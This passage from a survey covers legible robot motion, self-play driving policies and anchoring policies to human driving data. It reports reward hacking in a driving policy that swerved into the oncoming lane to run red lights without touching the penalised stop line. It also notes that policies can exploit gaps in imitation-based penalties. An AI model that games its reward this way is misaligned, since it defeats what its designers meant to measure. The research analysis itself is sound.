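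$$\text{Legibility}[\xi]-\lambda\,C[\xi],$$

where the limit determines the weight $\lambda$. The designer chooses how strange the motion may become instead of a rate of exchange between legibility and strangeness. In the example with the cups, a limit of 12 would stop the swing at about 10 cm.

To find a good limit, they recruited 320 people online and kept 297 usable responses. Each person watched one slow, 28-second video of a dot moving towards one of two goals, and stopped it as soon as they felt confident which goal it was heading for. A wrong answer scored zero, and a correct one scored more the earlier it came. They tested the most predictable path, labelled 0, and six others with limits of 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. These limits are on a scale specific to their scene and can't be compared with those in the table above.

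Every limit from 20 upwards gave significantly better results than the predictable path, and the best average came at 40. Dragan and Srinivasa had expected the results to get worse beyond some point, but the average did not fall significantly even at 320. Extreme exaggeration therefore seemed to do no harm, though it brought no further benefit.

At the high limits, people either answered right at the start or waited until the end, and hardly anyone stopped the video in the middle. An average can't show this, because it is the same whether half the viewers answer at once and half at the very end, or everyone answers halfway through.

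A follow-up with 90 people therefore fixed when viewers answered. They saw the first half of the trajectory for a limit of 0, 40 or 320, named the goal, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. After an adjustment that counted confident mistakes against a setting, confidence was higher at 40 than at either extreme. (The paper gives a p-value of 0.45 for the comparison with 320, probably a misprint for 0.045, which would fit the reported test statistic.) Viewers at 320 also believed much more strongly than those at 40 that the dot was heading for neither goal, an inference the formula leaves out.

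So the formula worked well for moderate swings but badly for extreme ones, and even the first test on people did not reveal the problem. Such extreme swings should be less likely when a person takes part in training, as in the button experiments, because a confused person presses late or presses the wrong button, and training penalises both. This protection depends on recording the person's reactions in a way that shows confusion, which the stopped videos did not do well.

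Hoang Dinh and colleagues criticise the formula on other grounds. They object that the tests used only two goals, so a viewer who guesses at random is right half the time, and that the formula can't adapt to individuals, who may have different ideas of what is efficient. The first objection makes the success rates harder to interpret, but it doesn't affect the comparison between settings, since a random guess was as likely to be right in each. The second is more serious, and Dragan and Srinivasa partly agree with it. People expect a dot on a screen to move in a straight line. For an arm with seven joints, Dragan and Srinivasa applied the same cost to the joint angles and got sensible-looking paths, but they warn that nobody knows whether observers have this cost in mind, especially for robots that look less like people. They suggest learning the cost from the observer's demonstrations. The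 alternative is to get people used to the way the robot moves, much as drivers get used to traffic conventions.

### From videos to making tea

In the tea experiment, Dragan and colleagues had 18 people gather tea ingredients beside a robot, which is harder than watching a dot. The robot used three kinds of motion: the twisting random-tree paths, predictable reaches and legible ones. Each round had four orders. The first two cups stood at the front and the other two at the back, so participants already knew the goal for the second and fourth orders. The cups were far apart for the first order. The third order was the main test, because the cups were close together and further from the robot.

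On that order, people worked out the right cup 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster. They took by far the longest with the random-tree paths, which were picked for being hard to read. On the first order, legible and predictable motion did equally well, as the formula would suggest for widely spaced cups.

The advantage of legible motion had mostly disappeared by the time the tea was ready. Fifteen people completed the whole order sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, but the average difference was not statistically significant. Some people identified the cup early but then hesitated and looked back at the arm to check. All the trajectories also had the same duration, so the arm moved faster along the longer, legible path. A robot already moving at its maximum safe speed would need extra time for that path, and the total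 times might be even closer.

When they had to choose, 12 of the 18 participants preferred the legible motion. They tended to rate it higher than predictable motion for teamwork and trust, but the differences were not statistically significant, and they felt equally safe with both.

Surprisingly, participants tended to rate the legible reach as the more predictable, although it was designed to be the less expected of the two. Some called it natural or direct, and some said, wrongly, that the straight reach had first gone towards the other cup. Ratings of legibility and predictability had a correlation of 0.91. Dragan and colleagues think people took whichever motion had made their job easier to be the one they had expected. To check this, they showed videos to 16 people who had no cup to identify and asked which motion matched their expectations. About 70% of the choices were for the one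 designed to be predictable.

This makes questionnaires a poor way to tell legibility from predictability during tasks that depend on reading the robot. It also suggests that the loss of predictability may matter less in practice than the formula implies, at least for moderate swings and tasks where early understanding is useful. Dragan and colleagues still recommend predictable motion when people work near a robot but don't need to know its next move.

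Some participants thought the arm was searching, playing or tricking them when it followed the random-tree paths. It pointed towards the wrong cup until late in the reach, which had the effect of a trick, but the planner had no representation of an observer and so could not have been trying to deceive anyone. Dragan and Srinivasa note that their method could also produce deliberately ambiguous or deceptive motion.

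### Ten scores for the same property

Wallkotter and colleagues compared ten measures of legibility from six papers. Researchers usually test a measure by generating one trajectory with it and another with a rival measure, then asking people which goal each robot is heading for. Comparing ten measures in pairs this way would take 45 experiments, each based on perhaps one movement between two fixed points.

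Wallkotter and colleagues reversed the order by first making a set of trajectories by hand, without using any of the measures. They showed people part of each trajectory, asked them to guess the goal, and took the share of correct guesses as its true legibility. They then scored the same trajectories with each measure and checked how well its ranking matched the people's. Testing another measure requires no new participants, because the guesses can be reused. One set of videos showed a real arm picking up one of three objects, and the other showed a simulated arm with four cubes, filmed from three angles.

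The measures differ greatly in what they take into account. The one from the button experiments needs a real person's guess. Another is minus the distance to the intended goal, which is also the ordinary reward for teaching an arm to reach. If this were a good measure of legibility, an arm trained only to reach would be learning legibility along with its task. In the example with the cups, halfway through the reach the hand is 21 cm from the right-hand cup on the straight path, 20 cm away with the 10 cm swing, and 95 cm away with the 1 m swing. The moderate swing therefore scores slightly higher than the straight path, and the extreme swing scores far lower. But the scores would be the same if there were no other cup to confuse with the right-hand one.

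Another measure applies Dragan and Srinivasa's formula to the hand's path as the observer sees it, instead of its path through the room, because a swing is useful only if it is visible. If a person sits at the side of the table, so that they see one cup behind the other, the hand's swing to the right moves it towards or away from them and is hard to judge. Wallkotter and colleagues found that the viewing angle and how much of the trajectory people had seen both influenced how legible they found it.

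They consider their method more thorough than the usual one because it tests a measure on a variety of trajectories. That is true for the kinds of trajectory in the set, but the method doesn't test the trajectories an optimiser would produce. The formula's problem with extreme swings appeared only when an optimiser searched for the highest score, and a set of sensible, handmade trajectories might never include such a swing. A measure could rank that set well and still give its highest score to a trajectory that would confuse observers. A designer who plans to optimise a measure needs to test it first on varied trajectories and then on the ones the optimiser produces.

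### Choosing when to be legible

Exaggerated movement takes time and energy, and it doesn't help when the cups are far apart. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues, 2026) addresses this trade-off by treating predictability and legibility as styles of a single policy. A diffusion policy starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a usable sequence of movements remains. An additional input sets the style, so the same network can produce a direct reach or an expressive one. The style still has to be chosen, and the observer model's legibility score could be used for this because it is low for the straight path when a scene is ambiguous. People would have to confirm that the switch comes at the right moments.

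Readable motion may also change how people teach a robot. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), 60 people supervised a pick-and-place robot and corrected it when they thought it necessary. Programs that learn from such corrections are usually built on the assumption that people step in only when the robot's objective differs significantly from theirs. People were more sensitive to flaws in a highly competent robot than in an incompetent one, both when its motion was legible and when it was predictable. They may therefore correct a small flaw in a competent robot but leave the same flaw uncorrected in an incompetent one. A program that doesn't account for this could wrongly treat the competent robot's objective as further from what the person wanted.

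## Driving learned by self-play: which traffic rules appear without a reward

Traffic rules help drivers anticipate one another, much as legible motion helps a person anticipate a robot. Some of these rules are arbitrary conventions, like the passing side that the agents of Chen and colleagues settled on in self-play. In *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020) looked for other traffic rules that emerge this way. Their simulated cars received +1 for reaching a destination and −1 for hitting something or leaving the road, with small penalties for abrupt commands and for remaining distance. The reward had no term for lanes, priority or traffic lights.

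The cars learned to obey the lights at a four-way junction without being rewarded for it. They observed each light only as a number with three possible values, and the researchers later worked out which value meant "stop" by watching the cars. A car alone on the map ignored the lights. Cars obeyed the lights more when there were more cars and more noise in their sensors, probably because a car that sees all the others clearly can find a gap without the lights. When there were only a few cars, they circled the junction as if it were a roundabout, but when there were eight, they kept to two lanes on the right. At a junction taken from a real map, cars gave way to whichever car had arrived first about 85% of the time.

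### GIGAFLOW's reward

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple trained a driving policy on a far larger scale in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025). Their simulator, GIGAFLOW, runs 38,400 worlds at once with up to 150 road users in each, and a single network controls all of them, from pedestrians to trucks. In less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors, the network drove 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving. The training used no recordings of human drivers.

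Self-play also gives a policy practice at recovering from its own mistakes. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) shows two policies starting close to the edge of a road. The one trained by self-play slows down and steers back to its lane, while the one trained to imitate people drifts off the road.

GIGAFLOW's reward has ten terms. In the table, $w$ is a weight that differs between road users.

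| Term | Reward | Range of $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | 1 for each waypoint and for the destination | none |
| Collision | $-(w+0.1\times\text{speed in m/s})$ | 0 to 3 |
| Leaving the road | $-w$ | 0 to 3 |
| Crossing the line at a red light | $-w$ | 0 to 1 |
| Discomfort | $-w$ per step for each limit on acceleration or jerk exceeded | 0 to 0.1 |
| Lane direction | penalty for facing oncoming traffic, larger at speed | 0.00025 to 0.025 |
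| Lane position | penalty for straying from a preferred line | 0.00025 to 0.0075 |
| Reversing | $-w$ per second | 0.00025 to 0.0075 |
| Moving | 0.0025 per second above 2.5 m/s in the lane's direction | none |
| Time | −0.000025 per second, except when stationary | none |

Each road user gets random weights at the start of an attempt. The preferred line also varies, by up to half a metre either side of the lane's centre, as does the distance within which a car must pass a waypoint. The network receives the weights of the road user it is controlling, so it learns many driving styles at once, and a designer can choose one after training by setting the weights. It doesn't receive other road users' weights, so it has to cope with drivers whose priorities are unknown.

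A penalty for running red lights doesn't guarantee that a car will wait. Each 0.3-second step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.999. For a goal worth 1, waiting 10 seconds lowers its value by about 0.03, and waiting a minute lowers it by about 0.18. A car with a red-light weight of 0.1 therefore does better by waiting if the light lasts 10 seconds, but by driving through if it lasts a minute. To avoid teaching cars to run long lights, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues limited red lights to 10 seconds in training. They found that the cars also waited at the much longer lights in some benchmarks.

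### Merging without a term for merging

Much of the policy's lawful driving was intentional. The reward penalised collisions, red lights and harsh acceleration, and encouraged cars to stay in their lanes and face the right way. (The paper's main text also mentions a penalty for running stop signs, but the full definition in its appendix covers only red lights.)

No reward term specified how cars should share the road without traffic lights, but they learned to merge in turn where lanes joined, to get through roundabouts and junctions without signals, and to resolve occasional gridlock. Some made multi-point turns when an accident blocked the way, even though reversing was penalised. Resolving gridlock is the least clear example of emergence, because the researchers found that the reward for moving helped policies avoid it.

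Each car maximises only its own reward, but it loses very little by letting another car in. Waiting three seconds for a goal worth 1 reduces its reward by about 0.01. A collision at 5 m/s reduces the reward of a car with a collision weight of 1.5 by a total of 2. Going first is therefore a bad choice for that car if the chance of a collision is above 0.01/2, or one in 200.

Merging took a lot of practice. In one test, an obstruction blocked all but one lane of a highway. After a billion steps of training, counted over all road users, the cars drove forward without crashing, but only those on the right got through. After 5 billion they could merge, though cars from the leftmost lane usually failed. After 100 billion every car got through reliably. A harder test, in which three streams of traffic had to merge into one without traffic lights, took a trillion steps.

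Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the policy's robustness by having it control all the cars in 50-car worlds. It covered an average of 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents, meaning collisions or departures from the road. Human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 km between crashes reported to the police, but the comparison is loose, mainly because every other driver in the test was a copy of the same policy. The researchers had also given every car cautious weights, removed the random disturbances to its motion, and let it make decisions 15 times a second instead of about three. They made vehicles appear 10 cm larger on each side to add a safety margin.

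### Tartu's streets

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes a policy trained with a similar approach at the University of Tartu in Estonia. The researchers hope to run the policy on a real car in the city, and their map of Tartu has 436 km of lanes. The reward has terms for waypoints, collisions, leaving the road, red lights, harsh acceleration, lane position, lane direction and speed. Most of the weights are random, as in GIGAFLOW.

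The reward has no term for the lines where a side road meets a main road. The map uses the same kind of line for stop signs and yield signs. Yield signs are far more common in Tartu, so the researchers treated every such line as a yield sign, and they did not want cars to stop there unless another vehicle was coming.

To see which rules the policy had learned, it was tested in scenes built on the map, with the weights set to their highest training values. In 128 scenes, a car had to turn left or right but started in the wrong lane. It turned from the wrong lane in only one of them. Before right turns it usually changed lanes almost immediately, but before left turns it changed lanes only one to three seconds before turning, which would give drivers behind it little warning.

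In another 63 scenes, a car on a main road and a car on a side road approached a junction or roundabout at speeds that would have made them collide, but they never did. The side-road car gave way in only 41% of the scenes (about 26 of 63), which is within the range that tossing a coin would produce. In the rest, the main-road car let it go first. When the researchers hid the lines from the policy and repeated the test, the outcome changed in one scene, where a side-road car that had previously gone first now gave way. The policy evidently didn't use the lines to determine which car went first.

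This makes sense because a collision penalty gives the cars a reason to avoid entering the junction together but doesn't favour either going first. The cars that Pal and colleagues trained did turn an arbitrary signal into a rule, but they relied on it more when their sensors were poor. The Tartu policy received the exact position and speed of nearby vehicles, so the lines may have added little. Sisask and colleagues plan to make training more realistic by adding hidden objects and detection errors, which would also test this explanation.

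The results for pedestrians were similar. The policy could distinguish them from vehicles only by features such as size and speed, and the reward had no term for giving way to them. When a pedestrian was walking over a crosswalk, the policy yielded in 85% of 64 scenes. It stopped before the crosswalk in 14% of the scenes and drove across behind the pedestrian without stopping in 71%. In the remaining 15% it drove across in front. When the pedestrian was waiting at the side of the road, it stopped in only 39% of scenes. A pedestrian on the road is an obstacle, but the car gains no reward by stopping for one who is still at the kerb.

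### Driving round the red line

The Tartu policy also ran many red lights in the CARLA driving simulator, a common benchmark. Sisask and colleagues reviewed 110 of these violations and estimate that about 84% arose because training and CARLA defined a violation differently. Training penalised a car for touching the stop line while the light was red. CARLA also counts a violation if the car has crossed the line but isn't fully inside the junction when the light turns red.

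The other 16%, about 18 violations, were reward hacking. The simulated stop line spans only the lane that enters the junction. The policy had learned to pull into the oncoming lane and enter the junction on red without touching the line.

With the weights used in the tests, a car can earn more reward by driving around the line at a red light than by waiting. The penalty for crossing the line is 1. The penalty for driving against the traffic is about 0.025 per step, or about 0.25 for a one-second detour, if the reward compares the car's direction with that of the lane it is in. The detour also gets the car to its next waypoint sooner than waiting does. Contact with a painted line is therefore a valid measure of running a red light only while cars stay in their lanes.

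Sisask and colleagues propose an extra penalty for driving through the junction itself while the light is red. They can't explain why GIGAFLOW's policy ran very few red lights in the same benchmark, since as far as they know it had a very similar model of the lights and a similar penalty.

### Deciding whether a car has yielded

The corresponding fix for side roads would be a penalty for failing to give way, but Sisask and colleagues have not found a general algorithm for deciding whether a car has yielded. A program can detect a collision by checking whether two outlines overlap. Yielding is harder to detect because it depends on what the other car would otherwise have done.

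For example, a program could penalise the side-road car whenever it enters the junction first. This would also penalise it for pulling out when the main-road car is still 200 m away, which is legal. The program could instead penalise it whenever the main-road car brakes, but that car may be braking for a bend or because it is about to turn. A minimum time gap, such as four seconds, seems more promising, but it depends on when the main-road car will arrive, and that car may speed up, turn off or stop to let someone out.

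A simulator could rerun each scene without the side-road car and check whether the main-road car would have gone faster. This would take extra computation, and the result would depend on how the main-road car had learned to drive. If it usually slowed near side roads, the comparison would show no delay, even when the side-road car had pulled out without yielding.

A count of stop-sign violations in CARLA doesn't show how many were dangerous. The researchers watched recordings of 117 violations. In 62%, there was no other vehicle the car needed to respond to. In 24%, the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. A penalty for every missed stop would treat all of these alike. For behaviour that is hard to write as a reward, Sisask and colleagues suggest adding recordings of human driving to self-play.

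### Why the scores differ

The Tartu policy scored far below GIGAFLOW's on CARLA's three sets of test routes. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with a penalty for infractions, and the maximum is 100.

| Routes | Tartu score | Tartu completion | GIGAFLOW score | GIGAFLOW completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard | 29 | 84% | 93 | 97% |
| LAV | 17 | 80% | 99 | 99% |
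| Longest6 | 23 | 67% | 92 | 99% |

Collisions explain little of this gap. Across all three sets, the Tartu policy was involved in 15 collisions with vehicles and one with a pedestrian, which Sisask and colleagues consider broadly similar to GIGAFLOW's record. It lost most of its points for red-light violations, stop-sign violations and unfinished routes. In 45% of the scenarios it left the planned route, often because stopped vehicles blocked the way to the next waypoint. In 17% it got stuck, sometimes in tight turns unlike those in Tartu. GIGAFLOW had an advantage here because it trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps.

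Scale may also matter. The Tartu network has about a tenth as many parameters as GIGAFLOW's and trained on 57 years of driving instead of 9,500. Sisask and colleagues list larger networks and longer training as one way to improve the results. But a second network of a different design, which they trained on 630 years of driving, had similarly low scores of 30, 27 and 18. More experience alone would not have corrected the mismatch at red lights, since the policy already satisfied its reward.

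### Copies and strangers

The 17.5-year figure and the 63 junction scenes share a weakness, because in both tests the same policy controlled every car. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark called BehaviorBench to measure how much this matters. They trained a policy by self-play with a simple, fixed reward for reaching its goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. They then tested it in 1,000 busy scenes from real recordings, changing only the program that controlled the other vehicles.

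| Other vehicles | At-fault collisions | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the policy | 0.5% | 96.9% |
| Another self-play policy, aggressive weights | 0.9% | 96.2% |
| The same, normal weights | 3.4% | 88.8% |
| Simple car-following rules | 4.0% | 80.2% |
| A model trained to imitate human drivers | 4.6% | 81.5% |
| The other self-play policy, cautious weights | 5.9% | 76.0% |
| Replayed recordings of human drivers | 21.2% | 63.7% |

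The policy almost never hit copies of itself, but it caused at least eight times as many collisions with rule-following cars, imitated drivers and replayed drivers. It also hit cautious cars more often than aggressive ones, so avoiding collisions seems to have depended more on how familiar the other cars' behaviour was than on how cautious it was.

The last row needs careful reading because replayed cars follow their recorded paths whatever the policy does, whereas a real driver would often brake. But collisions can still be avoided. A cautious rule-based planner caused them in only 3.1% of the same scenes, although it reached the goal in just 21.2%.

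More training didn't close the gap. Distelzweig and colleagues tested versions of the policy saved at intervals up to 100 billion steps. The policy's collisions with copies of itself stayed close to zero, while collisions with rule-following cars remained about ten times as frequent and showed no steady decline. The gap widened under a more complex reward, which had terms for comfort and lane-keeping, as GIGAFLOW's does, but with fixed weights.

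### Avoidance that depends on the other driver

The earlier merging example helps explain these results. In that example, going first gives a higher expected reward if the chance of a collision is below one in 200. When every other driver is a copy that brakes for a car pulling out, the chance may be far lower than that, so training favours pulling out. Because the copies keep braking, the danger doesn't show up in training. If another driver doesn't brake, the same manoeuvre causes a crash. The robots trained among pedestrians who always stepped aside had the same problem. The right collision penalty is hard to choose, and raising it makes no difference if the others always give way.

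Data from the Tartu training run also show that avoiding a collision depends on both drivers. Collision weights ranged from 0 to 1, and 49% of collisions involved at least one car with a weight below 0.1, although only about 19% of pairs should include such a car. When one car had a very low weight, the other car's weight made little difference, so a careful driver could only partly compensate for a careless one. Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policy relies too heavily on cooperation. In CARLA it sometimes pulled out to overtake while another car was approaching. Both cars braked in time, but then neither made way for the other.

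GIGAFLOW's varied drivers make cooperation less dependable in training. In addition to the random weights, up to 5% of road users occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes brake hard for no reason. If 5% of drivers fail to see other vehicles a fifth of the time, a car that assumes it has been seen will be wrong in 1% of encounters. This is twice the threshold in the merging example, so the assumption is no longer worth the risk.

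GIGAFLOW's policy did transfer well to unfamiliar traffic. On Waymax, a benchmark where simple rules control the other cars, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged only five of them to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. Distelzweig and colleagues accept that varying the weights is highly effective, but note that it needs a lot of training. Varying the weights may not be enough by itself, since the Tartu policy also trained with random weights and collided in 2.2% of Waymax scenes, compared with 0.43% for GIGAFLOW's. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports another exception to the pattern, as the gains from its self-play method, NOMAD, persisted when the other cars were replayed human drivers or policies from separate training runs.

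Drivers who can't count on cooperation may wait too long instead. In *CounterPlay*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a policy with random weights on BehaviorBench after 100 billion steps of self-play. Across eight kinds of traffic, it caused collisions in an average of 3.8% of the busy scenes, compared with about 5.5% for the fixed-reward policy of Distelzweig and colleagues. But it reached its goal in only 68% of them, compared with 84% for the fixed-reward policy, and ran out of time in 23%, mostly because it kept yielding or got deadlocked.

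Another billion steps of ordinary self-play fixed only 4.9% of these timeouts, while Wei and colleagues' method fixed 45.9% with the same amount of extra training. Their method returns to a moment before the car got stuck and has the same network try again with other weights, from cautious to aggressive. If the car reaches its goal without causing new crashes among the other vehicles or making existing ones happen earlier, the policy learns to imitate that attempt under its normal weights. The method also reduced the share of scenes with at-fault collisions from 3.75% to 2.57%, although ordinary self-play reduced it further, to 2.17%. Giving the original policy aggressive weights also helped it finish more often, but raised the share to 4.38%. Wei and colleagues did not measure how the improved policy affected the other vehicles, so some of its progress may depend on other cars braking for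 it.

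## Thirty minutes of human driving: using demonstrations in place of reward terms

Sisask and colleagues could not define yielding precisely enough to reward it, and suggested adding recordings of human driving to self-play. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) measured how much human driving this takes. Half an hour made a clear difference, though not on every measure.

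### A short reward and a copied driver

Their reward gives a car 1 for getting within 2 m of its destination in time, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. This is much shorter than GIGAFLOW's reward. No term covers lanes, following distance or giving way, so a car could earn the full reward by driving in reverse on the wrong side of the road.

The human driving comes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains 500,000 nine-second traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. Cornelisse and colleagues copied only Waymo's own vehicle, which an expert drove by hand, because the sensors tracked other vehicles less accurately and the skill of their drivers was unknown. From 200 scenes, or half an hour of driving, they trained a network called the anchor using behaviour cloning, and then froze the network.

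A second network learned to drive from scratch through self-play, over the equivalent of about 63 years. Its training minimised

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{PPO}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, and $L_{\text{PPO}}$ is the ordinary loss of the learning algorithm PPO. For an observation $o$, $\pi_\theta$ gives the policy's probability for each action and $\tau$ gives the anchor's. The average runs over the observations that the policy itself meets in self-play, including situations that no recording contains. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.075. The Kullback–Leibler divergence,

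$$D_{\text{KL}}(\tau\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_a\tau(a)\log\frac{\tau(a)}{\pi(a)},$$

is zero when the two agree and grows as the policy neglects actions that the anchor favours.

Suppose the anchor brakes at some junction 80% of the time and drives on 20% of the time. A policy with the same probabilities incurs no penalty. The divergence is 0.83 if the policy brakes only 20% of the time, and 3.19 if it brakes only 1% of the time. Because $\lambda$ is so small, the policy can still depart from the anchor where doing so earns enough reward.

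The policy needs this freedom because the anchor drives badly. In replayed traffic, the anchor trained on 30 minutes of driving reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road in only 37% of test scenes. The policy trained with this anchor did so in about 97%.

### Results among replayed drivers

In the main test, the policy controlled one car in each of 10,000 new scenes while all other road users followed their recorded paths. A collision counted as the policy's fault if the other vehicle was in front and its car was moving towards that vehicle. SMART is a model trained to imitate human drivers.

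| Training | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Arrived without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no human driving | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Self-play with 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play with 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Self-play with 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
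| SMART, 30 minutes | 12.5% | 17.9% | 16.8% | 37.9% |
| SMART, 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Half an hour of human driving reduced at-fault collisions by two thirds, to less than half the rate of a model trained on 52 days of driving. But the share of clean arrivals hardly changed, because cars left the road more than twice as often. With only 10 minutes of human driving, total collisions rose and clean arrivals fell.

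The recordings may account for part of the increase in departures from the road. When Cornelisse and colleagues replayed the human drivers' movements, rounded to the actions available in the simulator, 1.2% of attempts counted as leaving the road.

Collisions that were not the policy's fault also rose, from 0.6% without human driving to 1.3% with 30 minutes of it. This is probably because the replayed cars can't brake, so a car that goes slower than the original driver may be hit from behind.

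The policies with an anchor did drive more slowly. The reward has no term for speed, but training multiplies the value of a future reward by 0.99 for every tenth of a second of delay. The average attempt lasted 3.8 seconds without human driving and 6.4 seconds with an anchor, which reduces the value of reaching the destination to 0.68 and 0.53 respectively. Rushing was therefore a side effect of the discount, and the anchor partly corrected it. In videos, the anchored cars also kept larger gaps, avoided cutting in and gave way at junctions. Their collisions were milder too, and the share that changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph fell from 23.3% to 2.0%.

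The advantage was smaller when the other cars could react. Cornelisse and colleagues tested this in the 200 scenes where the most paths crossed. When the other cars replayed recorded trips, 30 minutes of human driving reduced at-fault collisions from 4.9% to 2.6%. When they followed simple rules for keeping their distance, it reduced collisions from 3.8% to 2.8%, and three hours of driving reduced them only to 3.6%. Clean arrivals stayed at about 89% in both cases. Neither test included human drivers who could react, so how the policy would perform among them is an open question.

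A policy can do well among replayed drivers without driving well in general. Policies trained directly among replayed drivers caused collisions in only 0.2% to 0.3% of such scenes, but they collided with copies of themselves in 0.8% to 1.2%. The self-play collision rate for policies trained by self-play with a 30-minute anchor was 0.2%.

The recordings also contributed more than the 30 minutes of driving. The maps, starting positions and destinations used in self-play came from up to 50,000 recorded scenes. With the same anchor but only 10 of these scenes, the policy caused collisions in 14% of tests. This information is much easier to collect than examples of good driving, but the policy would not have worked without it.

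### A larger model as the anchor

*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) had already used a much stronger anchor $\tau$, a model with about 3.2 million parameters trained on the Waymo recordings. The anchor takes the whole scene as input, while the policy $\pi$ has about 65,000 parameters and takes only its own surroundings. Training adds a reward proportional to $\log\tau(a)$ for each action $a$ and penalises the divergence in the opposite direction, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$.

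The direction of the divergence affects what the penalty discourages. *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on training language models, explains that a penalty in this direction discourages a policy from doing things that are unlikely under the anchor, but not from leaving out things the anchor would do. At the junction, a policy that always brakes would have a divergence of only 0.22 in this direction, but an infinite one in the direction that Cornelisse and colleagues use, because the policy never drives on.

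The likelihood reward has a different weakness, which is that it favours always taking the most common action. A policy that always brakes earns an average of −0.22, while one that copies the anchor's mixture of 80% and 20% earns −0.50. In experiments, the reward made the policy's behaviour less varied but no more realistic. On a scale where 1 would be a perfect match with recorded traffic, a policy with only the task reward scored 0.70. Adding the likelihood reward gave 0.69, and adding the divergence penalty instead gave 0.73. When Chang and colleagues kept the penalty but removed the reward for reaching the destination, the score was 0.74.

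Their anchor didn't need to be good either. One that scored only 0.64 for realism still produced a policy that scored 0.73. However, their small anchor, a model trained to imitate human drivers that observed only its own surroundings, barely improved realism, from 0.710 to 0.716. Cornelisse and colleagues got a larger gain from a similar anchor, from 0.680 to 0.725. They trained for 20 times as many steps, among other differences, so it is hard to tell why their gain was larger.

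### Norms that the task reward did not produce

In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that copying people is not enough. They had 96 people play a game in which a pedestrian and a car approach the same crossing. Each player starts with 50 points, loses points for changing speed and gains 50 for crossing first. If they collide, both lose their points, and the car's player is penalised a further 100 and the pedestrian's 150.

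From 3,456 games, the researchers identified three features of good coordination. The outcome becomes clear early. One player claims priority while the other yields. And priority tends to go to whoever has the advantage in position and speed. They then trained two policies by reinforcement learning. One received a reward based on its own progress and score, and the other received the additional terms

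$$0.010\,\frac{\Delta W}{100}-0.010\,\max(0,E-5.27)-0.020\,\frac{|S-90|}{90}.$$

$\Delta W$ is the change in the two players' combined expected score, and $E$ is the uncertainty about the outcome, added up over the game so far. $S$ is the sum of two angles, one for each player, that measure how much the player's behaviour favours the other, from 0° for pure self-interest to 90° for pure altruism. $S$ is below 90° if both rush, above 90° if both hold back, and close to 90° if one goes and the other waits.

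The estimated collision probability settled at about 15% for the policy with only the task reward and about 5% for the one with the extra terms. In a tournament, the first policy scored fairly well, but its partners scored lower.

The extra terms may not account for the whole difference between the policies. The second policy's reward also had twice the weight on predicted collision risk (0.030 instead of 0.015) and a lower weight on its own progress. Training lasted only 256,000 decisions, whereas GIGAFLOW's cars took billions of steps to learn to merge, so the norms might have emerged with more training.

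Yang and colleagues also trained four networks only to imitate the human players. None did as well as a network trained to copy a language model whose instructions stated the three principles. The network that learned only from the best games did worst of the four, probably because those games contained no examples of recovering from a bad start. Keeping only the best demonstrations can therefore remove information that a learner needs.

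The study did not test the anchor method, so these results don't rule it out. Both reinforcement learning policies began as copies of human players, but no penalty kept them close to human play afterwards. Such a penalty might have preserved the norms without anyone having to name them.

### Convention or accident

An anchor contains whatever the demonstrators did, for whatever reason. If drivers in the recordings kept left on one street because of a parked lorry that the data doesn't show, a policy trained to copy them may keep left there after the lorry has gone. The penalty depends only on how probable an action is under the anchor, so it discourages departures from this habit as strongly as departures from giving way. The policy described earlier that passed very close to obstacles picked up that habit from the way its designers smoothed the demonstrations.

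Measures of realism have the same fault. Chang and colleagues describe a recorded car that turned into a car park. Their policy lost points for driving straight on, which was equally legal. Policies also scored higher when they reproduced collisions and off-road driving that appeared in the recordings because of sensor errors.

More data makes a copy more accurate but may not make the penalty safe. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) points out that staying close to an imitation of a trusted person doesn't guarantee staying close to the person. Suppose that in some situation a driver would mount the pavement one time in a million, but a copy trained on limited data gives this a probability of 1%. A policy that always mounts the pavement then has a divergence of $\ln 100\approx4.6$ from the copy, in the direction Chang and colleagues use, but 13.8 from the real driver. A policy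 trained to maximise reward can exploit this gap. The paper proves, for one idealised kind of imitator, that the limit on divergence has to be fairly tight to prevent this and can be relaxed only extremely slowly as data accumulates.

### Pushing a robot arm

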